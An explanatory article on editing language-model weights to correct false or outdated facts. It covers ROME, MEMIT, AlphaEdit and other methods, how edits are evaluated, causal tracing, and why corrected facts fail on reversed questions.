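# Correcting false, outdated and harmful beliefs in language models by editing their weights

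## What is a weight edit, and how is a correction judged?

A weight edit is a small, targeted change to a language model's parameters that alters its answers about one fact or a listed set of facts. Most researchers call this model editing or knowledge editing. They began developing it around 2020 because retraining a large model every time the world changes or someone finds a mistake costs too much.

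For example, a model whose training text ends in early 2024 answers "Rishi Sunak" when a user asks who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is. Keir Starmer replaces Sunak in July 2024, and that summer an operator (a company or public body that runs the model for its own users) wants the model to name Starmer instead.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each computation passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that editing researchers mostly use, and each layer multiplies vectors by large matrices of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and afterwards they stay fixed. The training cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing,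 and the model in the example has a cutoff before the change of government. Its association between "prime minister" and "Sunak" sits in matrices that also encode many other facts, so an engineer can't overwrite it like a line in a file, and a careless change damages the other facts too.

### False, outdated and harmful beliefs

People who edit models use "belief" to mean what a model treats as true in its answers and reasoning, without implying that the model is conscious.

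The Sunak answer is an outdated belief because it was true when people wrote the training text. A false belief was wrong from the start, as when a model gives Sunak's birthplace as London (he was born in Southampton). After a correction, the model never needs to give the London answer again, but it should still answer "Sunak" when asked "Who was prime minister in 2023?" *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) treats such temporal knowledge as a separate problem and describes a benchmark that scores the historical question separately from the current one.

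A harmful belief is an error that causes harm when someone acts on it, such as a wrong maximum dose for a painkiller. It may be false or outdated, like a treatment guideline that doctors have since withdrawn. Correcting a harmful belief incompletely is more dangerous than doing so with other errors, because a patient can still be harmed if the model gives the right dose for one phrasing of the question and the old dose for another.

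### The edit and the ways of making it

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, and an edit as a replacement of the object:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

In the example, the edit changes (United Kingdom, prime minister, Rishi Sunak) to (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer). Many questions ask about the same triple, and the edit should change the model's answers to all of them. Researchers call these questions the scope of the edit. The rest of the model's behavior should stay the same.

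**Fine-tuning on the fact** continues ordinary training with the corrected sentence as the new example. It changes the original weights and tends to overfit when given a single example. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on edits from the benchmark CounterFact. The model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time but kept only 1% of the answers that should have stayed the same. LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power and memory, trains small extra matrices beside the frozen original weights. Synthetic document fine-tuning replaces the single sentence with many generated documents that all present the new fact as true.

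**Learned editors** use a second network to compute the weight change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best known, MEND. It takes the gradient, the direction in which fine-tuning would push each weight, and transforms it into a more targeted change to the original weights. Training penalizes MEND when the edited model misses a reworded question and when its output on an unrelated question shifts. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, too many for a small network to handle directly, but the gradient from one token is the product of two vectors, so MEND only processes those vectors. Once trained, MEND is fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 98 seconds with MEND and about 12 hours with ROME.

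**Locate-then-edit** methods also change the original weights. They pick layers thought to hold the fact and compute a change to a matrix there. When the model reads a subject, this matrix takes in a vector called the key and outputs another called the value. ROME solves for a change that makes the subject's key produce a value leading to the new object. MEMIT extends this to thousands of facts at once. According to *LOKI* (2026), AlphaEdit constrains each change to interfere as little as possible with earlier ones.

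Methods with **added parameters or memory** leave the original weights unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) introduced GRACE, which attaches a codebook of keys and values to one layer. If the vector arriving at that layer lies within a set distance of a stored key, that key's value replaces the layer's output. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one matrix and edits only the copy. For each question, it compares the outputs of the copy and the original, and uses the copy if they differ by more than a threshold.

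**Putting the fact in the prompt** requires no new parameters. The operator puts "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Keir Starmer" before the user's question and relies on the model to use it. When there are many corrections, a retrieval system looks up the relevant ones at answer time.

Strictly speaking, only fine-tuning, learned editors and locate-then-edit methods edit a model's weights. LoRA does too if the operator merges its matrices into the original weights. The other methods are easier to undo, since the operator can delete a codebook entry or a line of the prompt.

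### Four measures

Researchers judge an edit by asking the edited model questions and counting. For the prime minister the four main measures look like this:

| Measure | Counting rule | Example question | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Edited questions answered with the new object, divided by all edited questions | Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Keir Starmer |
| Generalization | Reworded or reformatted questions answered with the new object, divided by all such questions | Who is the UK PM? | Keir Starmer |
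| Portability | Correct answers to questions that depend on the edited fact, divided by all such questions | Who is the spouse of the British prime minister? | Victoria Starmer |
| Locality | Out-of-scope questions answered as before the edit, divided by all out-of-scope questions | What team does Messi play for? | Whatever the model answered before |

Papers use different names for these measures. Yao and colleagues call efficacy "reliability", while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) calls efficacy "rewrite accuracy" and generalization "rephrase accuracy". The most confusing name is "edit success", which means efficacy alone in *Learning to Edit* (2024) but covers both efficacy and generalization in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024).

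A method can do very well on one measure and badly on another. In Wang and colleagues' tests for WISE, Llama-2-7B with a single GRACE edit scored 0.99 on efficacy and 0.36 on generalization. After 1,000 edits, the scores were 0.93 and 0.08. Locality was perfect throughout. GRACE's codebook matched the exact question but few rephrasings of it. In the example, the edited model would answer "Starmer" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" but would usually still answer "Sunak" to "Who is the UK PM?"

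Portability came later than the other three. Yao and colleagues proposed it because paraphrases in the existing tests often changed only a word or two. They asked questions one step removed from the edit, like the one about the spouse, and reversed questions, such as "Which country has Keir Starmer as its prime minister?" They also asked questions that gave the subject under another name, although these test the same fact and could also count towards generalization. GPT-J edited with ROME had an efficacy of 99% on the ZsRE benchmark, but answered only 51% of the one-step questions correctly.

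If f is the model before the edit and f* the model after it, the first three measures compare f*(x) with the right answer to a question x, while locality compares it with f(x). An unchanged answer therefore passes the locality test even if it is false. For example, the change of government in July 2024 also replaced the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Jeremy Hunt, with Rachel Reeves. An operator who edits only the answer about the prime minister and then tests locality on the chancellor will count "Jeremy Hunt" as a success. To correct both answers, the operator has to list both as edits.

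Many benchmarks score locality against a fixed reference answer, which assumes that the model knew that answer before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested this assumption on 2,000 ZsRE locality questions with an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's answer agreed with the reference on about a third of them. For the other two thirds, comparison with the reference cannot show whether an edit preserved the model's belief, because the model never believed the reference answer. They propose comparing the probabilities that the model assigns before and after the edit, without a reference answer.

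All four measures can miss some failures. Edited models sometimes repeat themselves, or produce the new object whenever the subject comes up, for example answering "Keir Starmer" when asked for the capital of the United Kingdom. A locality test catches the second failure only if it includes questions about the same subject. Several papers therefore add a fluency score.

The number of edits also matters. In the usual benchmark, researchers make one edit, score the model and restore the old weights before moving on to the next fact. In real use, corrections accumulate, whether through sequential editing, which applies edits one after another to the same model, or batch editing, which applies many at once. Scores from single edits don't predict how well either will work.

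### Feeding the answer or letting the model write

These counting rules don't define when a model has "answered" with a given object. For years, editing papers mostly used teacher forcing, a technique from training in which the evaluator gives the model the correct answer up to a given token and checks only the next token it predicts.

Suppose that each name in the example consists of two tokens, and that the edit has failed, so the model's most probable first token is still "Rishi". The evaluator supplies "Keir" anyway and checks the model's prediction for the second token. In text about British politics, "Keir" is almost always followed by "Starmer", so the model gets that token right and the failed edit scores 50%. In free generation, which is all that users see, the model continues from its own "Rishi", writes "Sunak" and scores zero.

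Liu and colleagues measured this kind of credit for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE questions. Under teacher forcing, 37.6% of the answer tokens counted as correct when the model did not hold the reference belief, and 40.6% when it did. With a gap of only three percentage points, teacher forcing is a poor test of whether a model holds a belief. Requiring the whole reference string is no better, since the model produced it on only 0.5% of the questions where it held the belief. A model that writes "MIT" fails if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

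Teacher forcing also sets where the answer ends. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) let edited models generate until they stopped on their own, and found that many gave the right answer and then added text that made it wrong. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". An evaluation that cuts the output to the length of the expected answer keeps only "April 1st" and scores it as fully correct. Such evaluation choices account for much of the gap between the roughly 96% success reported in editing evaluations and the 38.5% the paper measured on questions the model had previously got wrong.

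### How the scoring changes the ranking

If lenient scoring raised every method's score by the same amount, an operator could still use the published tables to choose a method. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested whether the ranking of methods stays the same when the scoring changes. They compared MEMIT, LoRA, a prompt containing all the edited facts, and a prompt containing the four stored facts closest to the question. They used GPT-J and GPT2-XL, both small and old by 2025, partly because published MEMIT settings existed for both. They drew 2,048 examples from each of four benchmarks and made the edits in batches of 16.

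They scored the results in up to three ways. Token matching is the teacher-forced check described above. Multiple choice compares the probability of the new object with that of the old one and passes the edit if the new one is more likely, even if the model would in fact write something else entirely. Free generation lets the model write 20 tokens and searches them for the expected answer. Only CounterFact supports all three, because each of its entries is a counterfactual edit that replaces a true object with a false one (the composer Leonardo Balada worked in Pittsburgh, and the edit moves him to Paris) and so comes with two candidates to compare. On GPT2-XL the CounterFact scores were:

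| Scoring | Four retrieved facts in prompt | All facts in prompt | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching | 0.330 | 0.310 | 0.205 | 0.234 | 0.072 |
| Multiple choice | 0.766 | 0.745 | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.596 |
| Free generation | 0.444 | 0.404 | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.135 |

Of the four methods, MEMIT ranks first under multiple choice, third under free generation and last under token matching. Its rankings are the same on GPT-J. CounterFact is usually scored by multiple choice, so a reader of the standard results would pick MEMIT. But on these figures, an operator whose users read free text would do better with a prompt. On RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that follow from an edit or should survive it, the unedited model beat every method under free generation, partly because the benchmark includes questions that an unedited model answers correctly by design.

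The ranking of methods also depends on how many edits are made at once. With 64 edits to GPT-J on ZsRE, putting all the facts in the prompt scored 0.771 and MEMIT scored 0.731. With 512 edits, the facts were too long for the model to read at once, and the prompt's score fell to 0.549, while MEMIT scored 0.738.

Free generation is closest to what users see, but searching the output for a string can misjudge whether an edit worked. Pohl and colleagues had people rate 200 answers. Exact matching gave the same result as the raters for roughly nine in ten, but false successes became more common as the text passed about 30 tokens. In one case, the edited model was supposed to state that the Italian statesman Alcide De Gasperi worked in Rome. Its output said he worked in the Italian Parliament, but was counted as a success because it said three sentences later that he was born in Rome. Similarly,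 "Rishi Sunak, who faces Keir Starmer at the next election" would count as a successful correction of the prime minister to Starmer.

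## How does an edit change one fact and leave others alone?

A locate-then-edit method changes the value that a matrix returns for one subject's key and is designed to change the values for all other subjects as little as possible. How well this works depends largely on how similar the subjects' keys are.

### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Almost all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector, known as the hidden state, by one matrix, applies a function that suppresses negative numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer.

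The feed-forward parts contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write them as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the token's vector and f is the simple function. Each row of K is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. The matching row of V is the value that the layer adds when the key responds, and a stronger response adds more of it.

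Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by randomly sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly. Graduate students read the passages and found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word for up to 3.5% of the values was the word that came next in the corresponding key's top passage, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

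A single row does not hold a fact, however. A typical passage activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top word for the layer as a whole was not the top word for any of its individual values.

"Key" and "value" have different meanings in editing methods. The key k is the whole vector that enters the second matrix, W, and the value is the output vector v = Wk. A matrix can store many such pairs if their keys point in sufficiently different directions.

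### Causal tracing

A model has dozens of such matrices. To find out which ones matter for recalling a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing. They used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The model processed each statement in three ways:

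1. In the clean run, it read the statement normally, and the researchers saved every hidden state, one for each token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model lost track of the subject and "Seattle" became less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they repeated the corrupted run but put back one saved hidden state. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that state carried information needed for the answer.

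The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, since the model computes its answer there. At the subject's last token, most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

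Meng and colleagues then froze the feed-forward outputs at this token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring one from the higher layers still worked. Information from the lowest layers therefore had to pass through the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

They concluded that when the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the middle layers look up the landmark's properties and add them to the hidden state. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

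### The ROME update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the matrix W in one middle layer. Suppose the operator wants the model to continue "The United Kingdom's prime minister is" with "Keir Starmer". ROME makes the edit in three steps.

To find the key k, ROME runs the model on text that ends in "United Kingdom" and records the vector that enters W at the last token. Earlier words influence this vector, so k is its average over 50 short random texts placed before the subject.

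**Finding the new value.** ROME searches for a vector v* to replace the layer's feed-forward output at that token, so that the model answers "Keir Starmer". The search adjusts only this vector, not the weights.

**Solving for the weights.** The new matrix W′ has to satisfy W′k = v*. Infinitely many matrices do, and ROME picks the one that disturbs ordinary keys least. Let the columns of K now be a large sample of ordinary keys, and let Δ = W′ − W be the change. ROME minimizes the total squared disturbance

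‖ΔK‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), with C = KKᵀ

under the condition Δk = v* − Wk. (This assumes that training has already fitted W to the stored pairs as well as possible.) C is the second-moment matrix of the keys. It records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction, and researchers estimate it once from Wikipedia text. The standard method for minimizing under a condition, Lagrange multipliers, gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, and so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, for some vector Λ. Putting this into the condition gives Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk), and the result is

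W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The same formula shows what happens to any other key q. Its output shifts by

(v* − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The fraction on the right is a single number, so the edit moves the output for every key along the same line, by a distance that depends on the key.

A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let C be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0), Wk = (0, 1) and v* = (1, 0). The required change is v* − Wk = (1, −1), and Δ is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Four keys of length one then shift as follows:

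| Key | Angle to the edited key | Shift in output | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | (1, −1) | All |
| (0.9, 0.436) | 26° | (0.9, −0.9) | Nine tenths |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 84° | (0.1, −0.1) | One tenth |
| (0, 1) | 90° | (0, 0) | None |

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, and in such a space two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular. This is the main reason an edit can leave most facts alone. A subject whose key lies close to the edited one gets most of the change, whether or not the operator intends it.

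When ordinary keys favor some directions, ROME uses C to reduce an edit's effect on keys in those directions, which can increase its effect on rarer keys. Suppose that the edited key is (0.707, 0.707) and that many ordinary keys point along (1, 0). If C is the identity, a key at (1, 0) gets 71% of the change. If C is instead diagonal with entries 9 and 1, because ordinary keys use the first direction much more, that share falls to 14%. The share for a key at (0, 1) rises from 71% to 127%, but few ordinary keys point that way.

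Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new object more likely than the old one for practically all edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. To measure locality, they asked for the same relation about similar subjects. The true object was more likely than the new one for 75.4% of these questions, down from 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer did nearly as well on paraphrases (87.9%) but much worse on similar subjects (40.4%). All these figures compare only two candidate objects, which is a lenient test.

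### Several facts about one subject

The formula can distinguish the United Kingdom from France because their keys differ, but it can't distinguish the United Kingdom's prime minister from its capital this way. The prompts "The United Kingdom's prime minister is" and "The United Kingdom's capital is" are identical up to "Kingdom", and when the model processes that word, attention can't draw on anything after it. Both prompts therefore produce the same key there, and after the edit the edited layer outputs v* for both.

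No choice of C can prevent this. The model will still answer "London" only if v* contains what later layers need to find the capital, and if they read the right part of it for each question. (In "the capital of the United Kingdom", the relation comes before the subject and can influence the key. But ROME averages over preceding texts precisely so that the edit works after different openings.)

ROME therefore adds a second term to its search for v*. The full loss, averaged over the random preceding texts, is

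−log P(new object | prompt) + D_KL(edited prediction ‖ original prediction)

The first term rewards a high probability for "Keir Starmer". The second compares the model's predictions after "The United Kingdom is a" with and without v*. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. This term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", in which the model stops treating the United Kingdom as a country. But it checks only this one prompt, not prompts about the country's capital, currency or king.

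An example from Meng and colleagues' paper suggests that other facts change too. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that the physicist Pierre Curie often worked with his wife Marie on radiation research. After an edit that made medicine his field, it wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues count this as good generalization, since the text fits the new profession. But changing Curie's field is no reason to replace his collaborator. They warn that an edited model produces plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. Correcting a real error could therefore add new errors about the same person.

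Few studies directly measure whether an edit damages other knowledge about the same subject. CounterFact's locality questions are about other subjects, so they don't detect this damage. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) suggests that edits can erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject, but only as a possible explanation for poor results on relations.

The evidence is better for edits to two facts about the same subject. For example, the new prime minister and the new chancellor are both facts about the United Kingdom. A second ROME edit has to map the same key to a second value, which replaces the first. The first correction, "Starmer", is lost unless the search for the second value happens to preserve it.

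Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested whether a later edit about the same subject weakens an earlier one in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. They made a series of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different ones, and repeated each test 30 times. With ROME and MEMIT, the first edit scored much lower at the end of the series if the last edit shared its subject. When they edited two facts about the same subject in GPT-J, the cosine similarity of the keys was close to 1, the value for identical directions. CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject, too few to reveal the problem, so they built a benchmark that averages 4.9.

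### MEMIT

ROME solves for one key at a time. MEMIT stores a whole batch in one calculation and spreads it over several layers. Let K₁ contain the keys of the new facts as columns and V₁ the values they should produce. MEMIT looks for the matrix that gives the smallest total squared error on the old pairs and the new pairs together. The old matrix W already fits the old pairs (K₀, V₀) as well as possible, which means that

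WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

For the old and new pairs together, the same condition reads

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the error that the old matrix makes on the new facts and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ. Nobody can list everything that a model has stored, so MEMIT estimates C₀ as λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The number λ sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. For GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives a typical value of 15,000, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

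*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT both aim to preserve old pairs and memorize new ones, but ROME requires the new pair to be stored exactly, while MEMIT balances the two aims. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move the output for the edited key only halfway to the target of (1, 0), from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). A smaller λ would bring the output closer to the target but disturb other outputs more.

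MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J because causal tracing identified a range of layers there. For each subject, it first finds the hidden state after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Working upwards, it then has layer 3 supply one sixth of the required change, layer 4 one fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each step, since changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it.

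After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new object was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the true object was still more likely in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before the edits. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level.

MEMIT's compromise fails when several facts in a batch share a subject. Their keys are identical and the matrix can return only one value per key, so the formula gives roughly an average of the values needed. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with 100 facts about "John Smith" and with the same facts spread over 100 subjects. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 99% of the edits succeeded with different subjects and 38% with the shared one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 99% and 31%. With a shared subject,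 success dropped sharply with only two edits in the batch and fell below 50% with ten.

In the John Smith tests, locality was 98% or higher only because most of the edits failed and left the model almost unchanged.

Dong and colleagues then searched for one value that produces all the new objects for John Smith, each after its own relation. With 100 facts, this raised the success rate to 71% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 67% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single value can therefore encode many facts, and later layers can often retrieve the right one. An operator who wants to correct both the prime minister and the chancellor should search for one value that produces both.

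### AlphaEdit

In MEMIT, old knowledge and new facts compete within one sum. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove the competition by allowing changes only in directions that stored keys do not use. They draw 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collect the keys in K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the stored keys use that direction. They keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix Û and form the projection

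P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P deletes every part of it that lies in a used direction. A stored key has no other parts, so PK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The matrix returns the same values for all the stored keys, however large the change is. The preservation term then becomes unnecessary, and AlphaEdit adds

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to protect, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. For comparison, MEMIT with earlier edits uses RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. Researchers need to compute P only once for each edited matrix.

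Suppose keys have two dimensions and all stored keys point along (0, 1). P then deletes the second coordinate, so an edit to the key (1, 0) cannot affect them. But if the subject to be corrected also has the key (0, 1), P deletes the whole edit. Perfect protection would therefore make it impossible to correct any fact whose key is protected.

In practice the protection is only approximate. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. This leaves room for edits, but stored keys can still have small components in those directions, so an edit can also affect other facts. The method does not guarantee protection for subjects outside the sample.

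The test results fit this. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100:

| Share of questions where the intended object is more likely | No edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| Paraphrases | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Similar subjects | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit does far better than MEMIT here, yet the share for similar subjects still falls by more than 20 percentage points. The projection keeps W's outputs the same for the sampled keys, apart from the error the cutoff allows, but this doesn't guarantee that the model's other answers stay the same.

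Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same scores as the original paper on the models it tested. AlphaEdit also worked in Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8% of the edits succeeded and the score for similar subjects fell only from 84% to 80%. But in Gemma-2-2B, 45% of the CounterFact edits succeeded, and accuracy on the edited ZsRE questions was 0.4%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is an extra step in Gemma-2, which rescales the output of the feed-forward part before adding it to the hidden state. Later layers would then receive a different value from the one the editor solved for. AlphaEdit also failed in Phi-3, perhaps because Phi-3 combines matrices that other models keep separate.

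They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when these scores were high. They could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. The protection also weakened as the number of edits grew into the thousands.

### Does an edit have to be where the fact is?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the "locate-then-edit" method finds a stored fact and overwrites it, as its name suggests. If so, an edit should work best in the layer where causal tracing finds the fact. Of the 652 facts tested, all of which GPT-J knew, tracing placed many outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

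For each fact, they edited nine different layers with ROME and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect in the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing predicted the success of edits poorly, partly because ROME worked in almost every layer. ROME achieved at least 96% of the possible increase in the new object's probability in every tested layer except the last, which left tracing little to predict. But tracing also predicted poorly for paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT2-XL and for other editing methods. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks in which location should matter more, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing still added almost nothing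 to the prediction. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which imitates the tracing procedure. Even then, it explained only a further 3% of the variation in success.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that training happens to use some of them. Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit in one layer can override the others' contributions. They left this explanation for others to test. It agrees with Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If the explanation is right, the old fact may remain in the model after a successful edit, with a stronger signal added on top. A question that never produces the edited key, such as a reversed question that names Starmer and asks for the country, would not trigger that signal.

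Causal tracing is still useful for choosing which token to edit at. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and layers, edits worked best at the subject's last token, as tracing had indicated. Hase and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to the choice of layer in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Later studies give mixed results on whether stronger tracing effects predict better edits. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that they did, across both layers and words, in models that process speech and text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the tracing effect and the success of edits were strongly correlated in LLaDA (0.98) but much less so in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a much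 wider range of layers.

These results conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they seem to. The newer studies tested which layers are best to edit overall, while Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. Tracing may identify a good general region and still be of no use for an individual fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. The safer way to choose a layer is to try edits in several and measure the results, as the diffusion study did.

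A fact may also be more or less localized depending on how the model uses it. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a proof-of-concept study, found that recalling facts relied on a localized part of the model, while associative reasoning involved representations spread over many parts.

A model can also be designed to store each fact in one place. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied models with a separate memory made up of many small units, called experts. For each fact, one expert carried 93 to 98% of the weight when the model read the memory, and interfering with a different expert did not affect recall. The researchers also checked whether the model used the same expert when the fact was the second step of a two-step question, because otherwise a single edit would not correct both the direct answer and the two-step answer. Ordinary transformers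 have no designated place for each fact, so ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit rely on the subject's key instead.

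## Why does a corrected fact fail when the question is reversed?

In May 2024 Jakub Pachocki succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI. If an operator uses ROME to make this correction in an older model, the model then answers "Jakub Pachocki" when asked "Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI?" But it may name a different company when asked "Of which company is Jakub Pachocki the chief scientist?"

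ROME's change acts on the key that the model produces at the last token of "OpenAI". In the second question, "OpenAI" is the answer, so it doesn't appear in the prompt. The prompt contains "Jakub Pachocki" instead, which produces a different key, so the edited matrix returns nearly the same value as before the edit.

This explains only part of the failure, because models also struggle with reversed questions about facts they learned in ordinary training.

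### The reversal curse in ordinary training

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of documents the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. Each group contained 900 documents, with 30 paraphrases of every fact. A third group gave other facts in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences can be turned around. The researchers then asked new questions in both directions. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer this often:

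| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so it had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-7B failed in the same way, and a larger dataset didn't help.

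Models also fail on reversed questions about real facts, but less severely. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When given the parent and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they couldn't see GPT-4's training data, which probably mention the celebrity first more often.

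The usual explanation is that left-to-right training adjusts the weights to predict B after A but does nothing to make A more likely after B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) supports this with models that also had to fill in masked words. These models answered none of the reversed questions when the training never masked the entity that the question asks for. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced the problem by also training on text with the word order reversed but names left intact. But left-to-right training can't be the only cause, because He, Wei and colleagues, in *DiffER*, found the same failure in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words from the text on both sides.

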